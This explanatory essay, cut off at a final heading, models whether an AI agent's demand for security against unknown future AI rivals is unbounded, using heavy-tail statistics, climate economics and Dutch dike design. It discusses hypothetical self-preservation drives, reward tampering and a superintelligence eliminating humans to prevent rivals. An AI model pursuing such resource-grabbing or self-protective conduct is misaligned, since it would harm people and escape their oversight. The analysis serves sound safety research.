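# Heavy-tailed uncertainty about future AI rivals and whether demand for security has a limit

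## What does it mean to say that an agent's demand for security has no limit?

An agent that pursues a goal over a long time has a reason to protect what it has achieved. Several philosophers and computer scientists who study advanced artificial intelligence hold that some agents would always have a reason to acquire more protection, and would keep doing so however much they already had. It is harder to say how much protection is enough when the danger comes from an AI system that nobody has built yet. Such a system might be weak, or it might be stronger than anything that exists today, and an agent that cannot rule out the extreme cases may find that no level of defence makes it wholly safe.

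Suppose an agent's only goal is for one million paperclips to exist and go on existing. It has made them and stored them in a warehouse, and now it only has to keep them from harm. This goal is bounded, meaning that an agent can achieve it in full, since another paperclip would add nothing.

Suppose also that the agent maximizes expected utility. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and picks the act with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Let the utility be 1 if the paperclips survive and 0 if they do not. If leaving the warehouse as it stands gives the paperclips a 99% chance of survival, that act has an expected utility of 0.99. If a thicker wall would raise the chance to 99.5%, building it has an expected utility of 0.995, so the agent builds it. Saying that the agent "wants" the wall means only that it chooses to build the wall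 because doing so has the higher expected utility. The agent need not feel fear, or value walls or its own survival for their own sake.

Security, which here includes walls, spare copies and distance, helps with nearly any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that an agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Agents with very different goals would therefore share an instrumental reason to preserve themselves, as a means to those goals. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thought the survival of the goal was more basic than the survival of any one body. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), wrote that a system can copy itself, or create proxies that promote the same utilities, and scatter them in space so that the loss of any one matters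 less. He added that the original would still usually try to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's.

### Why the demand might never end

All of this shows only that the agent has some reason to seek some protection. The claim that it never stops seeking more needs further argument, and writers make that claim in different ways.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to control advanced AI, gave the simplest version in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example is the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which has the task of filling a cauldron. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so a second cauldronful adds nothing. But the broom maximises *expected* utility. If it assigns a probability of 99.9%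 to the cauldron being full, it can still gain up to 0.001 by raising that probability. A broom with spare resources will therefore keep trying to raise it, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" requires the water to stand slightly above the brim. It can continue even after the cauldron is full, because the probability can keep rising without reaching 1.

Bostrom had made much the same point about an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that they met the specification, then keep running more tests and gathering more resources for testing. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book, gives a version with ten paperclips. Each new test is worth much less than the last. Bostrom specifies that the agent continues anyway, provided that continuing has no relevant downside for it and no other act has a higher expected utility.

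That condition carries most of the weight. Suppose one more test, or one more layer of wall, raises the chance of success from 0.9990 to 0.9991. If the same resources could bring the agent 0.0002 of utility in some other way, it will leave the wall alone. If they could bring nothing, it will build. The value of the best other use is the opportunity cost of protection, and Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent never stops because its opportunity cost is zero. (What might raise that cost, even for an agent with a single goal, is a question for later.)

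The agent runs tests because it doubts whether it really made the paperclips, which is a question about the past. Guarding them concerns the future, and no count today, however careful, can settle whether somebody will take them in a thousand years. Bostrom treated defence separately. He imagined a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, that cares only about what happens in one small region of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest resources from far beyond that region, partly to build ever stronger defences around it. He assumed that acquiring these resources would take very little effort, though not none, because launching a single self-reproducing space probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. He thought the AI might well keep improving its safeguards indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns,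 as long as the effort needed to acquire new resources kept falling.

Bostrom wrote this about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He warned that his conclusions might need qualifying for an agent unsure whether other powerful superintelligences exist, because it faces strategic complications that nobody yet understands well. An agent that fears future rivals is close to that case, so we can't assume his argument applies to it.

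In a paper in *AI Magazine*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning, which trains software by giving it a numerical reward. An article in The Conversation explains their reasoning. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. At first the agent cannot tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads, because the two have always matched. A capable agent would test this, for instance by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and would find that the reward follows the camera. From then on it would act to make the camera read 1 and keep it reading 1 for ever.

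The argument then becomes one about security. Asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people could damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen spoke of an "ever-more-secure fortress" around the agent's sensors. The article also describes the agent spending an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against the remote chance of a comet strike. The agent would try to use every available joule if several assumptions hold, including that it can interfere with its own feedback and that it becomes powerful enough to win a contest with humans over energy. The conclusion also depends on the engineering claim that more energy always improves protection.

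Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher at the same institute, expect an agent with many aims to be less moderate than the broom or the camera agent, which each have a single simple aim. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a person's need for oxygen with their wish to improve the world. Enough air satisfies the need for oxygen, but nothing fully satisfies the wish to improve the world, so nothing satisfies the person's preferences as a whole. An AI system with many goals would likewise need only one that can never be fully satisfied. It might be a preference that more resources always serve better, a goal that the system is never certain it has achieved, or a single thing that it aims to defend until the end of time. In the last case the system would prefer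 to turn the universe's resources into defences, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. Even a system that cares only that a certain car is red could spend more energy on making sure it is red and on stopping anyone from ever painting it blue.

The more goals a system has, and the more tangled they are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is insatiable. This doesn't determine how much of the system's resources go to defence. If the system has two insatiable goals and only one concerns protection, the other competes for the same resources.

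In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares made the narrower argument that humanity, having just built one superintelligence, could build another that might be a match for the first, even if people alone were not. He judged that the first system would find it easier to kill everyone than to make all its infrastructure robust to whatever people built next or to watch them closely enough to stop them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied that a very powerful system could make itself safe from people with a minute share of its resources. They disagree about how much effort two ways of becoming safe would take, but neither argument implies that the system would seek more security forever. If removing people ended the supply of rivals, the system would need no further protection against human-built ones.

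### Rivals that do not exist yet

Soares's second superintelligence differs from the asteroid, the leak and the meddling human because it does not yet exist when the agent has to prepare for it. The agent can count an existing rival's machines, watch its behaviour, probe its defences and offer it terms, and each of these may narrow the agent's uncertainty or remove the need to fight. It can do none of this with a future rival. It can deal with the people who might build the rival, as Soares's argument supposes, but it knows the rival itself only through a probability distribution of how strong the rival might be and how likely each strength is.

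The simplest model uses two numbers. Let *x* be the rival's strength, on a scale where 1 is some fixed reference strength, and let *s* be the agent's security level, the greatest strength that its protection can withstand. The paperclips survive if *x* is no greater than *s*. If X is the unknown strength, the agent loses them with probability P(X > *s*). A real conflict would not fit on one scale so neatly, since a rival might be very good at breaking into computers and poor at breaking down walls, but a single scale makes it possible to compare strength and security numerically.

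The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values. A tail is thin if the probability of exceeding *x* falls at least exponentially fast as *x* grows, and heavy, or fat, if it falls more slowly. The standard example of a heavy tail is a power law, P(X > *x*) = *x*^(−α) for *x* of 1 or more, where the exponent α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. A power law with α equal to 1 compares with a plain exponential tail as follows.

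| Rival strength *x* | Heavy tail: *x*^(−1) | Thin tail: e^(−*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 (1 in 10) | about 0.000045 (1 in 22,000) |
| 100 | 0.01 (1 in 100) | about 4 × 10^(−44) |

An agent with the thin-tailed belief is already fairly safe at a security level of 10, and at 100 its remaining risk is negligible in practice. With the heavy-tailed belief, raising the level from 10 to 100 reduces the risk of losing everything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Doubling the level to 200 reduces it to 1 in 200, and each further halving requires another doubling. If a rival has already broken through a security level of 10, the agent should put the chance that the rival's strength also exceeds 20 at one half under the heavy-tailed power law and about 1 in 22,000 under the thin-tailed exponential. These calculations don't establish whether an agent has good grounds for a heavy-tailed belief about future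 AI systems.

### Three meanings of "no limit"

People who say that an agent's demand for security has no limit may mean any of three things. These claims differ in strength, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

*Infinite value* is the claim that the agent would give up any finite amount of anything else to get its first unit of protection. The paperclip agent does not value protection this way, because its utility runs from 0 to 1 and so no amount of protection can be worth more than 1 to it, however strong the rivals it expects. Infinite value could arise only if the possible losses had no upper limit. Even then, the claim would apply only to the first unit. A person dying of thirst might trade everything for a litre of water and still give up very little for the hundredth litre.

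*Spending everything* is the claim that the agent puts its whole budget into protection whatever the budget's size, whether 10 units of resources or a million. This requires that protection always help a little and that no other use of the resources help more, but it does not require large stakes. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips tests them without end for this reason. Cohen and his colleagues reach the same result for energy, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares for whatever resources remain once an AI system has met its other goals.

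*Growth without end* is the weakest of the claims. At each moment the agent wants a finite amount of protection and may have plenty of resources left over, but the amount it wants eventually exceeds any fixed level as its resources grow or time passes. For example, an agent that always spends the square root of its budget on defence would spend 10 out of 100, 100 out of 10,000, and 1,000 out of a million. Its spending has no ceiling, but the share of its budget spent on defence falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. Bostrom describes safeguards that keep improving while resources keep getting easier to acquire, which supports a claim of this kind but does not by itself show that defence would crowd out everything else.

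The difference between spending everything on security and having a demand for it that grows without end matters greatly to people who share a world with such an agent, because an agent whose demand only grows without end might leave them nearly all the resources. An agent with no other use for its resources will spend them all even to slightly reduce a risk of 4 × 10^(−44), so it behaves the same whether the tail is thin or heavy, as long as the tail never reaches zero. The heaviness of the tail matters when the agent has other uses for its resources, because the gain from more protection must then exceed the gain from those uses.

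## Why might an agent's beliefs about future rivals be heavy-tailed?

An agent cannot measure the strength of rivals that do not exist yet, so a heavy-tailed belief about them has to rest on argument. Economists and climate scientists faced a similar problem with extreme warming, which has no modern record, and found that ordinary-looking assumptions can produce heavy tails. Two of their arguments also apply to future rivals, and a third requires only that the rate of growth be uncertain.

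### Learning the spread from a few cases

Suppose the strengths of new AI systems follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has a thin tail. If the agent knows the mean and the standard deviation (how widely strengths vary around the mean), it can ignore the possibility of a rival ten standard deviations above the mean. But suppose it has to estimate the standard deviation from the systems it has seen.

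The economist Martin Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, derived what follows from this. His subject was future consumption under climate change, but the mathematics applies to any quantity *y* with a known mean μ and an unknown standard deviation σ. The agent starts with a prior, its belief about σ before it sees any data. Weitzman chose a standard prior for someone who knows nothing about σ, with a density proportional to 1/σ. The agent then observes *n* independent values and updates. Very large values of σ become less plausible, because they would make such modest observations unlikely, but their plausibility falls only as a power of σ and never reaches zero. Finally the agent averages the bell curves for all the values of σ, each weighted by its plausibility. The average is a Student-t distribution with *n* degrees of freedom, whose density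 is proportional to

(1 + (*y* − μ)²/(*nv*))^(−(*n*+1)/2),

where *v* is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. Far from the centre this density falls as *y*^(−(*n*+1)), so the probability of exceeding *y* falls as *y*^(−*n*). That is a power law with a tail index α equal to *n*.

The table gives the probability that the next value lies more than 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean, with the standard deviation estimated as √*v*.

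| Distance above the mean | Spread known for certain | Spread learned from 100 cases | Spread learned from 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 | about 8 × 10^(−24) | about 5 × 10^(−17) | 1 in 1.3 million |

Observing more cases makes the tail lighter, but no finite number of cases makes it thin. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) extended the result well beyond the bell curve, drawing on earlier work by Michael Schwarz. The result holds even for a bounded distribution, as long as the agent does not know its scale. Extreme events seldom appear in a sample, so a sample is a poor guide to how often they happen.

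The tail need not be very heavy, however. With ten relevant cases, α is 10, and doubling the security level far out in the tail divides the remaining risk by about 1,000. If α were 1, doubling it would only halve the risk. With a hundred relevant cases, the tail would still meet the definition of heavy but would be negligible in practice. The argument is therefore strongest when the agent has few relevant cases, and an agent worried about systems far stronger than any yet built could reasonably say it has almost no relevant cases.

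Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, traced the power law to the prior, which is itself heavy-tailed. One defence of that prior is that a person who knows nothing about a quantity should hold the same beliefs whether they measure it in metres or in feet. But another respected rule for representing ignorance, the principle of maximum entropy, gives an exponential prior, which removes the power law. Millner calls the resulting tail thin because he reserves "fat" for power laws, but it falls only about as fast as e^(−*cy*^(2/3)), for some constant *c*, which is slower than exponential and therefore still heavy. The agent's belief about σ would have to fall off at least as fast as a bell curve for this averaging to produce a thin tail. An agent that knows very little about future rivals would struggle to justify that much confidence.

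### Feedback in AI research

AI systems now help to build their successors. Suppose each unit of improvement speeds up research enough to yield a further *g* units, where *g* is between 0 and 1. Those *g* units yield *g*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

The feedback multiplies the original improvement by 2 if *g* is 0.5, by 10 if *g* is 0.9, and by 100 if *g* is 0.99.

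Now suppose the agent has no idea what *g* is and spreads its belief evenly between 0 and 1. The multiplier exceeds *x* exactly when *g* exceeds 1 − 1/*x*, which has probability 1/*x*. For the multiplier to exceed 100, for instance, *g* must lie between 0.99 and 1, which has a probability of 1 in 100. The multiplier therefore has a power-law tail with α equal to 1, far heavier than the tail that Weitzman's argument gives with ten cases, even though *g* itself cannot exceed 1.

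The climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker published similar algebra for global warming in 2007. Warming melts ice, the darker water beneath absorbs more sunlight, and the planet warms further. In their model, as Millner presents it, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by Δ*T*₀/(1 − *f*), where Δ*T*₀ is the warming without feedback, about 1.2°C, and *f* is the strength of the feedback. They gave *f* a bell curve instead of an even spread, and the probability of exceeding *x* degrees still fell as 1/*x*. The tail depends little on the exact shape of the belief about *f*, as long as the belief leaves some probability density at values of *f* close to 1.

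When the feedback is near 1, small changes in it have large effects. Weitzman used an estimate that warming would release enough greenhouse gas from natural stores to add 0.067 to *f*, which raised the warming that had a 1% chance of being exceeded from 10°C to about 22.6°C. By the same logic, an agent that is certain *g* is at most 0.9 can rule out any multiplier above 10. If its probability density instead falls linearly to zero at *g* = 1, as 2(1 − *g*), then the probability that the multiplier exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² and α is 2. If *g* reaches 1, the sum is infinite, and growth continues until something outside the formula stops it.

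Nobody has measured *g* for AI research directly. The closest evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on company data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (a year earlier, according to AP, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but this is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

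*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If that were the multiplier in the formula, *g* would be about 0.41. The two quantities correspond only loosely, because 1.7 is a speed at one moment and 1/(1 − *g*) is a total after all the feedback has happened. Even a multiplier of 3, the top of the range that METR would not find surprising, would put *g* at only 0.67. The heavy tail depends on the chance that *g* is close to 1, or will rise towards it as AI systems improve, and today's figure is not enough to determine that chance.

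Some of the evidence points to strong damping. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that AI may have to speed up researchers' labour tenfold to double the pace of overall progress. Part of progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises the figure to about ten. Cotra nevertheless thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

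The acceleration may also be limited to some capabilities. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A rival could improve very fast at such tasks and more slowly at others that matter in a conflict.

### An uncertain rate of growth

The agent may instead think of strength as growing by a percentage each year. If a rival starts at strength 1 and grows at a rate *r* for *T* years, its strength is e^(*rT*). If the agent's belief about *r* follows a bell curve, then so does the logarithm of strength, *rT*, and strength itself follows a lognormal distribution. Modest uncertainty about the rate becomes large uncertainty about the rival's strength, and the effect increases over longer periods because the standard deviation of the logarithm grows in proportion to *T*.

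Suppose an agent's median estimate of a rival's strength is 10, and one standard deviation is a factor of 10 in either direction. The table compares this belief with a power law (α = 1) that gives the same probability at a strength of 100.

| Rival strength *x* | Lognormal: probability of exceeding *x* | Power law: probability of exceeding *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
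| 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003% | 0.0016% |

The lognormal tail is heavy, since it falls more slowly than any exponential, but it is lighter than a power law and eventually drops below it. Weitzman counts it as fat-tailed, while Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of such distributions in environmental economics, keep "fat" for power laws and put the lognormal in a middle class. As the order in the table shows, an agent whose beliefs have the heavier tail does not have more to fear at every strength. Between strengths of 100 and about 6,000, the lognormal agent has more to fear than the power-law agent. If protection beyond that range would take too many resources anyway, the difference far out in the tail will never affect what the agent does.

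Both agents in the table know their own spread. If an agent must instead learn the spread of growth rates from *n* cases, Weitzman's argument applies to the logarithm of strength, as it applied to the logarithm of consumption, *y*, in his model. The probability that strength exceeds *x* then falls only as (ln *x*)^(−*n*), which is eventually slower than any power law.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

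Published forecasts give some idea of how uncertain well-informed people are. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has revised its views several times in a year. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident.

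Less than three months later the group changed its mind again, mainly because of METR's report. In November Lifland and colleagues all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly an AI system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

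Events with a 4% probability do happen, so one such surprise is weak evidence that the model was wrong. But forecasters who were surprised just after becoming more confident have some reason to doubt their own estimate of how far off they might be, which is the doubt in Weitzman's argument.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. If they are right, an AI system that does very well on tests could still need years to acquire factories, money or political influence. This is a reason to expect some kinds of rival to appear later, but it does not limit how strong they could become.

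None of these forecasts provides much evidence about the tail. Most of them are about dates, and an agent could be unsure whether the strongest possible rival will arrive in 2027 or 2060 while being certain that its strength will be exactly 50. Protection at a level of 50 would then suffice whenever the rival came. Another agent might know the exact date but have no idea how strong the rival will be. Dates matter more to an agent that needs to guard its paperclips only until 2040, because slower progress means weaker rivals by then. An agent that intends to guard them forever needs to know how strong rivals will eventually become.

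Feedback also takes time. After *m* rounds the multiplier is 1 + *g* + … + *g*^(*m*−1), which cannot exceed *m* if *g* is below 1. If each round takes a year, the multiplier cannot pass 10 within ten years, however close *g* is to 1. But if faster research shortens the rounds, more of them fit into the ten years. Millner describes a similar effect in the climate, where a more sensitive planet takes longer to reach its final temperature. In his simple model, warming by any given date is limited, even though eventual warming has no upper bound.

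A wide range of forecasts is not evidence of a heavy tail. Conte and Kelly point out that a high estimate for the worst 5% of cases can come from a heavy tail or from a thin one with a large spread. Although scientists have studied climate sensitivity for decades, Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested which of the two describes the published estimates.

### Physical limits

One objection is that physics limits how strong a rival can be. A computer needs energy and matter, and it can gather them only from places it has had time to reach at no more than the speed of light. Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. So there is some strength *B* that no rival can exceed by a given date, and a distribution that stops at *B* does not, strictly speaking, have a heavy tail.

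The limit on computation is a long way off. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10^26 watts, which is 4 × 10^17 times the power of a one-gigawatt data centre. But a rival's strength may grow much more slowly than the power it uses, and in some contests more computing doesn't help at all. For example, no amount of computing can break a properly used one-time pad, a cipher whose secret random key is as long as the message. The limit on useful strength could therefore be far below the limit on computation, but nobody knows where it is.

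Knowing only that a ceiling exists doesn't remove the heavy tail. Suppose the strengths of AI systems are spread evenly between zero and some ceiling, and the agent represents its ignorance of the ceiling's height with the same kind of prior that Weitzman used. If it has seen *n* systems, the strongest of strength *m*, the probability that the next one exceeds some greater strength *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*n*/(*n* + 1), which is again a power law. A physical limit can cut this tail off at *B*, but the tail below *B* stays as it was.

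If the power law with α equal to 1 is cut off at 10^17, the probability that a rival is stronger than a security level of 1,000 falls from 0.001 by about 10^(−17). An agent deciding whether to raise its level to 2,000 would make the same choice with or without the cut-off. A physical limit on rivals' strength does end the demand for security, since protection against impossible rivals has no value, but that end may lie far beyond any level the agent has the resources to reach.

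The cut-off has a larger effect on the average strength of a rival, which matters if stronger rivals do more damage. Without a cut-off, a power law with α equal to 1 has an infinite average. With a cut-off at 10^17, the average is about 39, and moving the cut-off to 10^34 only doubles it. With α equal to 0.5, the average depends almost entirely on the cut-off, and the same move raises it from about 300 million to 10^17.

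Weitzman responded to the objection that cutting off the tail makes an infinite answer finite, but its size then depends on an arbitrary choice. In 2009 he argued that even if a law of physics ruled out warming above some temperature, little would change in practice, because people know so little about the damage at very high temperatures that the possible loss would remain effectively unbounded.

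Christopher Costello and colleagues found otherwise, as Conte and Kelly report. In their model, the amount worth paying to remove all climate damage stayed between 3% and 5% of consumption whether they capped warming at 20°C or 50°C. But they assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of economic output, while Weitzman thought that 10–20°C might destroy everything. Both this disagreement and Weitzman's result about an infinite willingness to pay concern how the loss grows. The agent guarding a million paperclips can lose no more to a rival of strength 10^17 than to one that barely gets through the wall, so Weitzman's reply does not apply to it directly. A distant cut-off matters little for that agent because it hardly changes the probability of losing.

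### Ignorance and real variation

Two agents can hold the same heavy-tailed distribution for the next rival, one because it doesn't know some fixed fact and the other because rivals vary widely. Climate sensitivity is a single fact about the Earth, so the tail of its distribution expresses what scientists don't know and would vanish if they learned the answer. Hurricane damage varies from storm to storm, and the next storm would be just as variable even if we knew the distribution perfectly. Conte and Kelly fitted a bell curve to the damage from American hurricanes and found that only 1% of storms should cost more than $31.1 billion. Three of the last 71 had done so, about four times as many as the curve predicts, and a formal test rejected a thin tail.

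The difference is large for an agent facing several rivals. Suppose its security level is 100 and each rival has a 1% chance of being stronger. If every developer ends up at the same strength, set by one unknown fact such as the value of *g*, then either all the rivals can defeat the agent or none can, and its risk stays at 1% whether it meets one rival or a hundred. If rivals instead vary independently, as hurricanes roughly do, the risk is about 10% with ten rivals and 63% with a hundred. An agent that survives the first rival can conclude that it is safe from the rest if they all have the same strength, but it learns almost nothing about them if they vary independently. When the risk depends on one unknown fact, the agent can also gain by studying that fact before adding more security, though how much it could learn over time is a separate question.

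The arguments from feedback and from growth are mainly about ignorance of how strongly AI speeds up its own development, or how fast it grows. These may turn out to be much the same for every developer. Weitzman's argument combines ignorance with variation, since each case varies in his model but the heavy tail comes from not knowing by how much. To show that rivals themselves vary in a heavy-tailed way, an agent would need a record of many powerful AI systems and how strong each one was, similar to the record for hurricanes. Nobody has such a record for systems much stronger than today's.

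## How much security is worth buying when the possible loss is fixed?

Suppose an agent has a heavy-tailed belief about how strong its next rival will be. In the simplest case, it faces one rival and, like the agent guarding its paperclips, loses the same amount however strong the rival that defeats it. The model below is a made-up illustration of this case. Its numbers are not estimates, and nobody has fitted it to real AI systems.

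### The stopping rule

Let *L* be the utility that the agent loses if a rival stronger than its security level *s* appears. Let *k* be the utility that it gives up for each unit of security, because it could have used the same resources for something else. The agent chooses *s* to minimise the expected loss plus the cost of protection:

*L*·P(X > *s*) + *k*·*s*.

One more small unit of security helps only against rivals just above the present level *s*, since the agent can already withstand weaker ones and much stronger ones will still get through. The chance of such a rival is the probability density *f*(*s*), so the marginal value of security is *L*·*f*(*s*). The agent keeps buying while this value is greater than *k*, and stops when the two are equal.

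For a power law the density is α*s*^(−α−1), and the best level is

*s* = (α*L*/*k*)^(1/(α+1)).

For an exponential tail with rate 1 the density is e^(−*s*), and the best level is ln(*L*/*k*).

Let *L* be 1 and *k* be one millionth, so each unit of security costs a millionth of the paperclips' value. The last three columns are percentages of *L*.

| Belief about the rival | Best security level | Spent on protection | Remaining risk | Total |
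|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail | about 14 | 0.0014% | 0.0001% | 0.0015% |
| Power law, α = 2 | about 126 | 0.013% | 0.006% | 0.019% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | about 6,300 | 0.63% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

With α equal to 1, raising security from 500 to 1,000 costs 0.0005 and cuts the risk from 0.002 to 0.001, so the increase is worth buying. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 costs 0.001 and cuts the risk by only 0.0005. The agent therefore stops at 1,000, although it knows that stronger rivals are possible and that more security would make it safer.

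A heavy tail produces a large demand for security, but not by itself an endless one. The agent with α equal to 1 buys about 70 times as much security as the agent with the exponential belief. But the marginal value of security falls as 1/*s*², so it eventually drops below any fixed cost.

The heavy tail also leaves the agent in more danger. The agent with α equal to 0.5 spends far more on protection than the agent with the exponential belief, but its chance of losing everything is still more than 12,000 times higher. At the best level for a power law, spending on protection is always α times the remaining expected loss, so the first agent spends half as much as it still expects to lose. The agent with the exponential belief spends about 14 times as much as it still expects to lose.

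Demand for security does not keep rising as the tail gets even heavier. At α = 0.1 the best level is about 35,000, which costs 3.5% of *L* and leaves a 35% risk. At α = 0.01 it falls back to about 9,000, because each unit of security reduces the risk so little that the agent accepts a 91% risk. At this value of *k*, the agent would spend no more than about 3.5% of what it is protecting, whatever the index of the power law.

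An agent may not know which kind of tail is right, and one mistake is much worse than the other. If it assumes an exponential tail and buys only 14 units of security when the truth is a power law with α = 1, it runs a 7% risk of losing everything. If it buys 1,000 units when the truth is an exponential tail, it wastes 0.1% of what it has. Even an agent that gives the power law only 1% credence, and the exponential 99%, does best to buy 100 units rather than 14.

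### What makes the demand grow

With *k* fixed, the demand rises without limit only if *L* does. Multiplying *L* by 100 multiplies the best level by 10 when α is 1, but adds only 4.6 units when the tail is exponential. The remaining expected loss behaves differently too. Under the exponential belief it always equals *k*, however large *L* becomes. Under the power law with α = 1 it grows as the square root of *L*, so an agent with more to lose buys more protection and still expects to lose more. (Here *L* grows because the agent values its possessions more. A loss that depends on the strength of the rival is a different problem, which the next section takes up.)

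The demand for security also rises without limit as *k* falls towards zero, and the agent gives up less utility in total. If *k* drops from a millionth to a hundred-millionth, the best level for α = 1 rises from 1,000 to 10,000, while the utility given up falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

*k* can fall because the agent becomes wealthier. Suppose the agent has *R* units of resources, each of which buys one unit of security, and that using all of them elsewhere would bring a utility of 1. Then *k* is 1/*R*, and for α = 1 the best level of security is the square root of *R*. This is the earlier example, in which demand grows without limit but takes a shrinking share of the budget. A heavier tail only slows the shrinking. With α = 0.5, the share still falls from 0.63% of a million units to 0.0063% of a trillion. An agent with no other use for its resources has a *k* of exactly zero, so under this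 rule more security is always worth buying.

All of this assumes that every unit of security costs the same. If the cost grows as the square of the level instead, at *k*·*s*², the best level for α = 1 drops from 1,000 to about 79. In other cases, extra strength costs almost nothing. Adding one bit to an encryption key, for example, doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. If every doubling of *s* costs the same amount, risk that falls as a power law in strength falls exponentially with spending, and a heavy tail is no harder to secure against than a thin one. The right level of security therefore depends on how risk falls with spending, which depends on the technology of defence as much as on the rivals.

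### Dutch dikes

The Netherlands faced almost exactly this decision after the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people there. The water rose far above any level known before. A government committee appointed in 1940 had concluded that floods have no upper limit, so no dike could be completely safe.

The mathematician David van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, worked out how high the dikes should be anyway. He assumed that a flood either stays below the dike and does no damage or overtops it and destroys everything behind it, worth *V*. Records from Hook of Holland since 1888 fitted an exponential tail, in which the yearly probability of a flood falls as e^(−*aX*) when engineers raise the dike by *X* metres. Each metre costs *k*. If *p* is the yearly probability at the existing height and *r* is the interest rate, which converts yearly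 losses into a single present sum, the best increase in his simplest version is

*X* = (1/*a*)·ln(*apV*/(*rk*)).

This formula is the logarithm from the table with a few more constants. After allowing for economic growth and sinking land, van Dantzig settled on a dike height of roughly 6 metres, compared with the existing 4.25 metres. Using the most pessimistic plausible value for every constant gave 6.73 metres.

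Van Dantzig wanted to count the lives that a flood would take, but he found that any sum he thought acceptable for them would barely change the dike height, because the height depends on the logarithm of the loss *V*. At his most cautious value of *a*, doubling *V* adds 27 centimetres. Under a power law with α = 1, doubling the loss would raise the security level by 41%, so how much the agent cares about its loss matters much more.

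Van Dantzig admitted he had no grounds for assuming that the exponential line would hold beyond the recorded floods. The highest floods tended to be higher than the line predicted, perhaps because a different type of storm caused them. He relied on the records because he had nothing better, but an agent thinking about future rivals has no such records.

Van Dantzig's solution was later corrected for economic growth. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), from CPB, the Dutch government's economic research institute, points out that his solution returns to the same flood probability after each investment. As a country grows richer, a flood would destroy more, so the probability has to keep falling to hold the expected loss within a constant range. Protection that was once sufficient can therefore become too weak even if the sea stays the same.

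### Self-protection in economics

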